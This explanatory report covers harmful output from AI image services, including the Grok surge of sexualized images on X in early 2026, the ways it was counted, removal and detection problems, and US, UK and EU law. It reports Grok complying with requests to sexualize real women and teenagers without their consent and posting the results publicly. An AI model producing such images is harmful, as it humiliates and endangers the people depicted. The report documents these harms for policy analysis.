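People who want stricter defaults can point out that a mistaken refusal usually just wastes some of a user's time and annoys them, while a graphic self-harm image could hurt a vulnerable person. Children may not know how to avoid such images, and most parents will never read a list of settings. The public health researchers go further and call for more outside oversight, because several of the services they tested often produced pictures that could encourage unhealthy behavior.

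The opposing argument is that mistaken refusals are far more common, and are more likely to affect artists, nurses and midwives than people who draw landscapes. If 1% of images are sexual and a filter performs like Amazon's, it blocks more than seven harmless images for every sexual one it catches. Riccio and colleagues add that a Google image search returned thousands of results for each of their prompts, and that adults can switch off Google's filter for explicit results.

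Comparing an image service to a search engine is fair for a picture of breastfeeding, which is easy to find and harms nobody. The comparison is weaker for other requests, because an image service can make pictures that don't already exist, such as one of a classmate or of a body slightly thinner than the user's own.

Adjustable limits would settle part of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues note that social media sites often let people filter sexual or violent content instead of banning it for everyone. An image service could do the same for bloody fantasy scenes and nude statues, with a strict setting for teenagers and a looser one for adults who choose it. The service would need a way to tell which users are teenagers. Adjustable limits would also be wrong for sexual pictures of real people, because the person harmed is not the one choosing the setting.

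Companies could also make the argument easier to settle by publishing both the share of harmful images their filters miss and the share of harmless requests they block. A company that reports only the first can improve its score by refusing more requests of every kind. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 using only prompts meant to break its rules, so the test cannot measure how many harmless requests the service refuses. OpenAI also cautions that the test does not show how often such rule-breaking prompts occur in ordinary use.

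## How do generated images spread to public websites?

Some image services publish their users' pictures automatically, and people copy pictures from one site to another. In the best-documented case, xAI's Grok chatbot posted more than 4.4 million images on the social network X in nine days around New Year 2026. By one estimate, at least 1.8 million of them were sexualized. By another, Grok posted 3 million sexualized images over 11 days. Such pictures can stay online for months, partly because deleting a post doesn't delete every copy.

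### Galleries that are public by default

Midjourney's terms make everything a user creates "publicly viewable and remixable" by default, so other people can see the pictures and make their own versions. Subscribers to the Pro and Mega plans can use Stealth mode to hide their pictures, but Midjourney promises only its "best efforts" not to publish them. Even in Stealth mode, everyone in a shared Discord chat room can see the pictures made there.

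A public gallery makes a filter failure more serious. If Midjourney produced a gory picture by mistake, anyone browsing could see it, including 13-year-olds, until the user or the company removed it. On a private service, only the user would see it. However, someone is also more likely to report a picture that is public.

Midjourney's terms offer little to people who appear in a picture without their consent. The company's formal takedown procedure covers copyright and trademarks. Someone who found a humiliating picture of themselves could still complain, but Midjourney only reserves the right to investigate and doesn't promise to. Users also give the company a permanent license to display and distribute their pictures, which continues even after they leave the service.

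### Copies, customized models and open files

Midjourney lets users share their own pictures elsewhere, though it asks them to consider how other people might view the images. Once a picture is posted on another site, Midjourney's filters and bans have little effect, because the receiving site decides whether it stays up. In 2023, for example, people shared generated pictures on an eating-disorder forum, where a picture that seemed harmless on the service that made it could be dangerous.

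Some sites also distribute the models themselves. On Civitai, for example, people share retrained models along with pictures made with them. Giakoumoglou and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found a significant portion of the site's images and models was devoted to NSFW and abusive material. Removing a picture from such a site achieves less than removing it from an ordinary gallery, because anyone who has downloaded the model can make another.

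Companies can also expose pictures that users thought were private. If a company leaves a database open to the internet, anyone who finds its address can look through it. The "share" buttons in chatbots are a more ordinary risk. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European research group AI Forensics, warns that these buttons can make a conversation searchable on the web even if the user never posts it on a social network.

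Published pictures can also end up in training data. Princeton researchers deliberately trained their i1 model on three collections of images produced by other models. A developer who gathers images from the web may include generated ones without knowing it. If the developer's classifiers miss a harmful picture, the next model can learn from it.

### How Grok came to publish sexualized images

In late 2025, xAI owned both Grok and X, where Grok has a public account. A user could reply to someone's photograph, ask the Grok account to change it, and get the new picture as a public reply. The picture was therefore published as soon as it was made, whereas most chatbots show the picture to the user, who then decides whether to share it.

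Grok's pictures usually appeared beneath another person's post. For the AI Forensics report *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected about 50,000 posts mentioning the Grok account between December 25 and January 1. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of the replies the person addressing Grok had not written the original post. In at least a quarter of the collected posts, the user asked for a picture.

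Requests to undress people increased during December, a few months after xAI introduced its "spicy" mode. Use of the image tool then surged on December 29, shortly after Musk announced a feature for editing any image on X with one click, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026) reports in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*. The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) dates the surge in interest to December 31, when Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. The Grok account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

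Some of the women in the pictures were actresses, musicians or influencers, while others seemed to be ordinary users of X. "I didn't give you my permission", one woman wrote on January 5 about a sexualized picture of herself. Bouchaud also found teenagers who had posted photographs of themselves with innocent requests, such as asking to be shown as a ballerina. Other users, many of them men, then asked Grok to put the same teenagers in revealing clothes or sexual poses, and it did.

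Some of the abuse did not have a sexual purpose. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Grok edited an image to put a bikini on the corpse of a woman whom an immigration officer had killed in Minneapolis, and that it accepted a request to dress a Holocaust survivor in a swastika bikini.

A PG-13 limit alone would not have prevented much of this, because a picture of a woman in a bikini can be well within PG-13 even if she did not agree to it.

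### How researchers reached 3 million

The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not look at every picture. It estimated the total in four steps:

1. Its researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced on X from December 29 to January 8.
2. An AI tool picked out the photorealistic images that showed people in a sexualized way.
3. A second, AI-assisted process looked for children among them, and staff checked that each child was clearly under 18.
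4. The researchers applied the shares they found in the sample to the full set of images.

The sample contained 12,995 sexualized images (65%), including 101 that showed children (0.5%). These counts scale up to about 3 million sexualized images, including about 23,000 that showed children.

The larger figure has little sampling error. With a random sample of 20,000 images, the 95% margin of error on a share of 65% is about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images, in either direction. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on 101 cases. Sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

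Mistakes by the AI tool matter more than chance. The tool's reported F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 95%, but this doesn't show whether it flagged too many images or too few. If all its mistakes were false alarms, precision would be about 90% and the true total would be about 2.7 million. If they were all misses, the true total would be about 3.3 million. This range is roughly ten times as wide as the one from chance, and it assumes that the tool did as well on these images as in the group's tests.

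The estimate also depends on a broad definition. An image counted as sexualized if it showed sexual fluids, a person in a sexual position or situation, or a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. A realistic picture of an adult or child in a swimsuit on a beach would qualify, so the 23,000 figure is not a count of illegal abuse images. But it may leave out many older teenagers, because staff included only people who were clearly under 18.

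The figure of 3 million also does not measure how many people Grok undressed without consent, because the researchers did not collect the prompts or the original photographs. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves or pictures that were already sexualized, and others may have described an invented person.

### Two other counts

Conger and colleagues reached a lower figure with a different method. They used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images that Grok posted from January 1 to 7, and a second model to judge whether the images were sexual. They then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

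| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the images examined | December 29 to January 8 | January 1 to 7 | December 25 to January 1 |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualized people of any age or sex, including people in swimwear | Sexualized images of women | People in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis |
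| Share | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 3 million in 11 days | At least 1.8 million in nine days | None |

The gap between 3 million and 1.8 million is smaller than it looks, because one count includes men and children while the other includes only women, and the periods differ by two days. The newspaper also describes its estimate as conservative. Its article links to the documentation for OpenAI's moderation model, which the newspaper may have used to identify sexual images. If so, its count probably missed many of the milder ones, because that model detected only three in ten sexual images in the October 2026 test by Giakoumoglou and colleagues.

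Bouchaud's figure of 53%, the easiest to misread, refers to clothing, and a bikini was enough for an image to count. The security company Malwarebytes wrongly states in its article *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) that 53% of the images "contained explicit imagery".

Google's Gemini model judged that 2% of the report's images, or about 400, showed someone who looked 18 or younger. This count includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and people who were fully dressed. Bouchaud checked these images by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire. Some of the children in the full set of about 400 looked younger than five. The 30 images are 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of the share that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found. Bouchaud and the Center used different definitions, and most of Bouchaud's images came from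 before the peak.

Bouchaud collected images without filtering for content but does not claim that they represent everything Grok produced, so the 53% should not be multiplied by 4.4 million. A manual check of 100 images supported the automatic results, though a sample that small could miss an error of several percentage points.

In all three counts, different teams using different tools still found that around half of the images showed people in sexualized or very revealing ways, and nobody had to trick the system to get them. Copyleaks, a company that makes AI detectors, identified about one non-consensual sexualized image a minute on December 31, according to Indicator. The 3 million estimate works out at 190 a minute, but Copyleaks counted only images that seemed non-consensual, in the part of the stream it observed.

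Conger and colleagues compare the surge with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, which closed in 2025. At its peak in 2023, the forum hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people. The comparison shows how quickly a mainstream social network can spread such material, but the forum's material may have been more severe, since its videos were openly sexual and the surge consisted of still pictures, including some of people in bikinis.

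Outside researchers need data from X to make counts like these, and X has not made it easy to get. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. In *Sexualized images on X*, written for the research group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh says that X blocked the group's study of sexual images made without consent, and that the problem on the network goes well beyond Grok.

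### What X and xAI did about it

On January 3, Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. By January 9, X had limited image generation to paying subscribers, and the number of images dropped sharply. According to AI Forensics, verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterward.

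X announced stronger measures on January 14, which Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, sets out for the German broadcaster DW:

- The Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothes, whoever asked.
- X would block the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".
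- Making and editing images would remain limited to paying subscribers.

The restriction on editing photographs applied everywhere, but the restriction on generating new pictures depended on local law. A user in a country without such a law could therefore still ask Grok in X for a new picture of a celebrity in a bikini.

On X itself, AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from around half to below 10% by January 13–14. This drop came no later than the announcement, so either X had changed something earlier or subscribers had asked for different pictures. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then did not fulfill most requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

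The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual pictures in private. AI Forensics analyzed about 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Its brief doesn't explain how the group chose these conversations, so that share may not apply to Grok's users in general. Still, the finding shows that the app and website could produce far more explicit pictures than the account on X.

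Nine Reuters reporters ran dozens of prompts through Grok after the new limits took effect and still obtained sexualized images of people who had not consented, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). Malwarebytes' July article gives figures for what appears to be the same test. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round five days later. The reporters chose prompts to probe the limits, so ordinary users would have seen much lower rates. With so few prompts, the drop between the rounds could be due to chance.

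In June 2026, five months after the January promises, WIRED found that Grok's platform was still hosting sexualized deepfakes of famous women. xAI removed the links that the magazine had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). The images may not have come from the January surge, but xAI acted on them only after journalists found them, which suggests that its own checks had missed them or that it wasn't checking.

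In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that Grok still generated banned content, according to *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026). Several governments opened investigations or blocked Grok, and California's attorney general began looking into whether xAI had broken state law.

### Confirmed images of child sexual abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organization that traces child sexual abuse images online and works to have them removed. In October, IWF (2026) warned that it had found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports 6,310 images for the half-year and 4,512 for 2025, so analysts were confirming them at nearly three times the 2025 rate. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which the analysts recorded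 age and sex.

The new count covers only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), which relays a report from The Guardian. Video is a growing part of the problem. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that the foundation assessed 8,029 generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. That total includes video, so it is not comparable with the 6,310 still images.

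These numbers show how many images analysts found and confirmed. They don't show how many exist, for several reasons:

- Analysts can assess only what people report to them or what they find themselves. Pictures on a private computer or in a closed chat group may never reach them.
- The total can rise because more images exist, because more people report them, or because the foundation searches more effectively. A single large collection could also change it noticeably.
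- A generated image that looks completely real may end up in the statistics for photographs.
- The number of images is not the number of children. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* cautions that some children may appear repeatedly in its data.

The foundation's six-month count is also much smaller than the estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children that Grok made in 11 days. The two figures are compatible because each of the 6,310 images met the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, while the larger estimate includes children in swimwear and is scaled up from 101 examples. According to Indicator, the foundation has also linked Grok to more serious material, reporting that people had used the standalone app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

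Reports from children give another partial view. People under 18 in the UK can use a service called Report Remove to report nude or sexual images of themselves that someone has shared or might share. Analysts assess the picture, and the helpline Childline supports the child. In the first half of 2026, 420 reports involved pictures that the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of these pictures may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI. Many children also never report, out of shame or because they haven't heard of the service.

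None of these counts covers gore or self-harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and The New York Times looked for sexualized images, and the Internet Watch Foundation deals with child sexual abuse. Bouchaud found pictures of executions by the Islamic State group in the Grok sample, along with Nazi symbols and terrorist propaganda. Bouchaud did not count these images, so the findings show that Grok published violent material but not how much.

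The sampling method behind the 3 million estimate would work less well for self-harm. If 0.1% of the images on a site showed self-harm, a sample of 20,000 would contain about 20 of them. A tool that caught only 15%, as OpenAI's moderation model did in October 2026, would find about three. An estimate based on three images would be almost useless, so people would have to examine much more of the sample by eye.

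### Why removal is difficult

A social network post and its picture usually have separate web addresses, so a company may delete the post but leave the picture file on its servers. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that Grok images from deleted posts remained available to anyone with the direct address. On January 15, 29% of the sampled images of children were still accessible on X, including one in which a user had turned a child's before-school selfie into a bikini picture.

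Copies on other sites are harder to deal with, because the person in the picture has to find each one and persuade a different company to act. Digital fingerprints help, because a site that has a picture's fingerprint can block new uploads of it even if no user reports them. X compares uploads with fingerprints of known child abuse images and works with StopNCII.org, a service that lets websites block intimate images shared without consent.

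Fingerprint matching can't detect a new picture that someone generates from the same original photograph. Before image generators, an abuser usually had a limited number of pictures to spread. Now a website can remove every known picture of someone and still receive a new one the next day.

### Labels that get lost

A website could treat generated pictures more carefully if it knew which ones they were. Services can attach this information in three ways:

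| Kind of label | How it works | How a picture loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible mark | Words or a logo in the picture | Someone crops it out or paints over it |
| Metadata | A record in the file of how someone made it | Someone takes a screenshot, or a website strips the record |
| Invisible watermark | A pattern of tiny changes that software can read | Heavy editing or compression weakens the pattern |

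Metadata can show which tool made an image and when, but it is easily lost by accident because many people share pictures as screenshots. An invisible watermark survives a screenshot more often, but a website needs the right software to read it. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can usually leave out both the metadata and the watermark.

X labels some manipulated media that could deceive people and cause harm. Midjourney's terms forbid users from misleading others about where a picture came from, but this rule relies on users' honesty and does not mark the file. People can therefore infer very little about a picture's origin from a missing label.

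Even a label that stays attached to an image solves only part of the problem. A viewer who knows that a sexual picture of a classmate is fake can still share it to humiliate her. Labels help more against deception, such as when someone presents a generated image of an execution as news.

### Detectors that do worse on explicit pictures

When an image has no label, a website can use a detector, which estimates from the picture alone whether a model made it. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested four detectors on the images that people had rated for harm. Developers had originally trained all four on non-explicit Stable Diffusion images made from captions of everyday scenes. For three of the detectors, the researchers also tested a version trained further on social media pictures, some of them explicit.

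The table gives each detector's average score, from 0 to 100, for the likelihood that the images were generated. Every image was generated, so higher is better.

| Detector | Original: safe images | Original: extreme images | Retrained: safe images | Retrained: extreme images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | 87.6 | 79.9 | 81.4 | 97.3 |
| DeFake | 77.9 | 67.0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| RINE | 57.5 | 48.9 | 74.7 | 88.9 |
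| NPR | 34.4 | 24.4 | 60.0 | 73.1 |

All four original detectors gave lower scores to extreme images than to safe ones, apparently because they had learned what generated pictures of ordinary scenes look like and did less well on subjects they had not seen. After retraining, the pattern reversed. SPAI became much better on extreme images but slightly worse on safe ones, while RINE and NPR improved on both.

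The scores are averages, not the share of images a website would catch. If SPAI gave half the extreme images a score of 100 and the rest 60, its average would be 80. A website would then catch all of them with a threshold of 50, but only half with a threshold of 70. "Extreme" also covers any kind of harm, and raters gave that rating to far more images from gore prompts than from sexual ones, so the results may reflect gore more than pornography.

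The test also included no real photographs. A detector that gave every picture a score of 97 would do very well in this table but would be useless to a website, because it would label real news photographs of a war as fake. Before relying on the retrained version of SPAI, a website's operators would need to know how often it labels real pictures as fake, especially pictures of violence and nudity.

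## What does the law require of image services?

No law in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union requires an image service to keep its pictures within PG-13. The law is strictest about sexual images of children, and it now also covers many generated intimate images of real adults. Company policy mostly governs gore and self-harm pictures of invented people, except where children may see them on a public site.

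The law can impose a duty on the user who asks for a picture, the company that runs the image service, or the website that hosts the result.

| Kind of image | User | Image service | Hosting site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Making or sharing them is usually a crime | EU ban on systems without adequate safeguards | Must act once it knows of them |
| Intimate images of real adults | Sharing without consent is a crime in the US and UK; in the UK, so is creating them | Same EU ban; UK offenses for making or supplying nudification tools | Removal within 48 hours in the US and UK |
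| Gore and self-harm, invented people | Usually legal | Few duties | UK sites must protect children from some of it |

### Sexual images of children

According to Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, it is a crime in the UK to possess an intimate or sexual image of anyone under 18, even if the image is artificial. England, Wales and Northern Ireland also ban some sexual drawings and cartoons of children.

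US law depends more on whether the picture looks real or shows a real child. Federal law treats a generated picture of sexually explicit conduct as child pornography if it is indistinguishable from one of a real minor, or if someone has altered it to show an identifiable child. Congress adopted the "indistinguishable" test after the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban on pictures that only appeared to show minors in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The court reasoned that producing such pictures abused no child.

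A separate federal law covers obscene sexual pictures of children, including drawings, even if the child does not exist. In 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin ruled that the government could not use it to punish a man for possessing AI-generated pictures at home, because the Supreme Court had protected private possession of obscene material in 1969. The judge let the charge of producing the pictures stand, and the government appealed the ruling on possession.

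A 2011 directive requires EU countries to criminalize realistic sexual images of children. They may make an exception for someone who creates such an image purely for private use, if the person used no real abuse material to make it and there is no risk of it spreading.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the estimated 23,000 sexualized images of children that Grok generated as child sexual abuse material, but that estimate used a broader definition than these laws do.

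### The Take It Down Act and its 48-hour deadline

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable adult without consent, if the publisher intends harm or causes it. It also covers generated pictures that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the picture shows a minor.

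Since May 19, 2026, the Act has also required websites and apps that mainly carry their users' material to run a removal process:

1. The person in the picture, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies it and states in good faith that they did not consent.
2. The site removes the picture within 48 hours.
3. The site makes reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.
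4. If the site fails to comply, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can take action against it.

The removal duty applies to hosting, so it barely affects a service that shows a picture only to the person who requested it. Midjourney's public gallery is closer to what Congress meant to cover, though the company could argue that it mainly offers a tool for making pictures rather than a forum for sharing them.

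The Act also defines "intimate" images as those showing nudity, sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct, so the definition would not cover many of the bikini pictures that Grok posted, however humiliating they were.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) report in *Targeted and Ignored* that the UK also has a 48-hour deadline, but EU law sets no fixed one. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. Only eight of the 50, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual pictures that were still online. Others appeared on pages that linked their name or portrait to a "nudifier" app, or in search results for pictures that may never have existed.

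Shultz and colleagues argue that EU law depends too much on victims finding and reporting pictures. The law's strictest duties apply to the largest platforms, but most of the pictures are on small sites, often based outside the EU. A 48-hour deadline would not solve this, because it starts only when someone complains, and a small offshore site may ignore it.

The UK has gone further in punishing the people who make these pictures. Sharing an intimate image without consent, or threatening to, was already a crime. Since February 6, 2026, creating one without consent or asking someone else to do so has also been a crime, so a user can break the law without showing the picture to anyone. New offenses also cover people who make or supply nudification tools, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on them. In September, Ofcom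 (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images.

### What the EU ban on nudification covers

The EU tries to prevent these pictures by regulating the systems that make them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and the ban began to apply on December 2, 2026. The ban covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material, and systems that produce realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent.

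"Intimate parts" means the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts or nipples. The following examples all involve pictures made without consent.

| Picture | Within the ban? |
|---|---|
| A realistic nude of a real woman | Yes |
| A realistic picture of her in a bikini | No, unless it exposes intimate parts |
| A cartoon nude of her | No |
| A realistic nude of an invented adult | No |
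| An existing nude photograph of her with a new background | No |
| An existing nude photograph of her, altered to show a sexual act | Yes |

Medical uses are exempt if the patient consents, or if a doctor needs the picture to treat someone who cannot consent. The rule on child abuse material has its own exceptions, including police work and tests of whether a system complies with the ban.

The ban applies to companies that offer either a system intended to make forbidden pictures or a general system that foreseeably and repeatedly makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and correct reported misuse. An ordinary image service therefore does not break the law just because one forbidden picture gets through.

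The European Union lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking prompts and classifying finished pictures. These safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk. Many companies publish no test results. They might still comply, but they would need evidence to show a regulator.

Open-weight models are harder to correct, because the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. Under the regulation, this limit affects which corrections count as reasonable. The developer is also responsible only for outcomes that can be produced without "significant technical modification". Switching off a removable safety checker can take very little work, so it is unclear whether that would count as significant.

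The ban also covers "deployers", but they break it only if they use a system to make forbidden pictures on purpose. The AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal reasons, so a teenager at home who uses it to undress a classmate in a photograph would be subject to national criminal law instead. A separate directive gives EU countries until June 2027 to criminalize making and publicly sharing sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm.

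Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Enforcement may be uneven at first. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament believe Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lack a proper enforcement framework. This should matter more for small nudification apps than for Grok, because the European Commission itself supervises AI systems that are built into the largest platforms or made by the same company as their underlying general-purpose model.

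The details of the EU's ban on AI apps that create sexual images without consent may become clearer in 2027. The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until January 8, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

### The cases over Grok

Nearly a year after Grok filled X with sexualized pictures, the main British and EU investigations have not produced a final decision.

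| Authority | Subject | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Whether X protected UK users from illegal content | Open since January 12; Ofcom promised an update before the end of the year |
| European Commission | Whether X met its duties under the Digital Services Act | Open since January 26 |
| California's attorney general | Whether xAI broke state law | Opened in January; progress unclear |

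Ofcom has published the most about its case. It contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator narrowed the case on October 14 to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that some users could see pornography on X without proving they were adults, but X fixed this flaw, which was not directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom made no finding on whether X had broken its duties to children, and it may return to the question.

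If Ofcom concludes that X probably broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let the company respond before making a final decision. It can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

The investigation covers X but not xAI's separate Grok app and website. In February, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there, because the UK's Online Safety Act mainly regulates search engines, pornography sites and services where users share material with one another. Ofcom could therefore act on the public replies but not on the more explicit pictures that users made in the app. Britain's data protection regulator is investigating both companies' use of personal data, which fills part of this gap.

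The Commission is using the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. On December 3, Vergnolle still treated the outcome as open and asked whether Europe needs more AI rules or better enforcement of its existing ones. The delay supports her concern about enforcement, but the new ban also covers generators that never publish their pictures, which the platform rules do not cover.

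California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed his investigation with a letter in January demanding that xAI stop creating and distributing illegal sexual images.

A court may rule on a victim's case before the regulators finish. Jess Asato, a British member of Parliament, has asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). The case tests whether an AI company is liable for what its system produces. In the US, Section 230 protects websites from most lawsuits over what other people post. It applies poorly to generated images because it covers only information that someone else provided, although a company could argue that the user's prompt provided the harmful part.

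### Are gore and self-harm left to companies?

For pictures that a user makes in private, the claim that companies set the limits is largely true. It is less true of public websites in the UK, where the Online Safety Act protects children from two relevant groups of material:

- **Self-harm:** Sites must prevent children of any age from encountering material that encourages suicide, self-injury or eating disorders, or gives instructions for them. Pornography is in the same group.
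- **Violence:** Sites must protect children in age groups at risk from realistic serious violence and from serious injuries shown in graphic detail.

The Act covers "realistic" violence as well as real violence, so a generated picture of an invented person can fall under it. It is also stricter than PG-13 about eating disorders. A UK site would have to keep a thinspiration picture from children if it promoted an eating disorder, even if it showed no nudity or injury. The self-harm rule would not apply to an ordinary portrait of someone with healed scars, because the portrait does not encourage self-harm.

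These duties depend on how the picture reaches the child. If a 14-year-old asks an image service for a battlefield scene and is the only person who sees the resulting picture of open wounds, the Act's child-safety duties generally do not apply, because Ofcom treats a one-to-one exchange with a chatbot as outside them unless the chatbot searches the web. The duties probably do apply if the same picture appears in a gallery that other users can browse. On December 8, the UK government opened a seven-week consultation on bringing more chatbots under the law, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The announcement mentions illegal content, but most gore is legal.

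Criminal law covers only extreme cases. In the UK, it can be a crime to send someone a picture to encourage them to seriously harm themselves, but it is not a crime to make a disturbing picture for personal use. Germany bans distributing some pictures that glorify or trivialize cruel violence, even against invented human-like beings.

The EU's nudification ban does not cover gore. The Digital Services Act requires platforms open to minors to take appropriate steps to keep them safe, but it sets no limit on blood. Since August 2, the AI Act has also required AI-generated pictures to carry machine-readable marks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A gory picture meets this requirement if it carries the correct mark.

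American governments have much less power to act. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. It held that violent material, unlike obscene sexual material, keeps its constitutional protection even when the audience is young. A state law that forced image services to keep gore within PG-13 would face the same objection.

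### Can a company be held to "PG-13"?

A company that advertises a content limit can create a legal obligation for itself. The FTC can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, even if the company didn't intend to deceive them. Midjourney says it tries to keep its service "PG-13 and family friendly", and a parent could rely on that when deciding whether to let a teenager use it.

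Although this states only an aim, evidence that Midjourney had no working check for gore could still show that the claim was misleading. A regulator would have a stronger case if the same words appeared on a sign-up page, because few parents read terms of service.

In 2024, the FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney acted over a comparable claim. They accused NGL, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, of falsely saying that its AI moderation filtered out bullying and other harmful messages. NGL agreed to pay $5 million and stop offering the app to anyone under 18. The settlement also covered other accusations, and no court decided how well a filter must work before a company can advertise it.

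Many online services are offered "as is". In American contract law, this phrase usually removes promises that the law would otherwise imply, such as fitness for ordinary use. It is less effective against a promise the company has stated explicitly, and it does not stop the FTC from acting against deception. These contract rules developed for physical goods, so it is uncertain how they apply to an image service.

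British consumers have stronger rights. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires paid digital content to match its description and be of satisfactory quality, and sellers cannot disclaim these rights. A business also cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. But a British parent would have to show that Midjourney had promised more than to make an effort. A refund for one unsuitable picture would be small, so a regulator is more likely than a parent to test the claim.

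### Free-expression objections

American digital-rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opposed the Take It Down Act's removal process. They argued that people could misuse it against lawful pictures, such as news photographs or consensual pornography. A site has 48 hours to decide, faces legal action if it wrongly leaves a picture up, and has legal protection if it removes one in good faith. The safest choice is therefore to delete any picture someone complains about. The Act also doesn't guarantee an appeal for the person who posted the picture.

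Supporters have a good argument for fast removal, which is that a sexual picture may spread across the internet within hours and waiting for a full hearing would make removal almost useless. But this does not explain the lack of an appeal, because a site could take a picture down within 48 hours and restore it later if the complaint proved false.

*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, calls the EU's nudification ban rushed and points out that the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing prohibited practices. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the bill through the European Parliament, defended the ban, arguing that nudification apps humiliate and degrade real people, mostly women. His answer, quoted in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, explains the urgency but not why lawmakers chose this procedure.

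The European Union acknowledges that the ban interferes with free expression but considers the interference proportionate. It points to the exceptions for consent, for unrealistic pictures and for people who cannot be identified, which leave most nude art unaffected. But a service that fears a fine of 7% of its turnover might block all nudity, including the statues and medical pictures that the law permits.

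Restrictions on fictional gore are harder to justify, because the picture shows no real victim. Britain limits what children can see, so adults can still make and view such images, though they may have to prove their age first. Private companies can still set stricter limits. The First Amendment restrains only American governments, so Midjourney can ban blood from its service even though California probably could not require it to.
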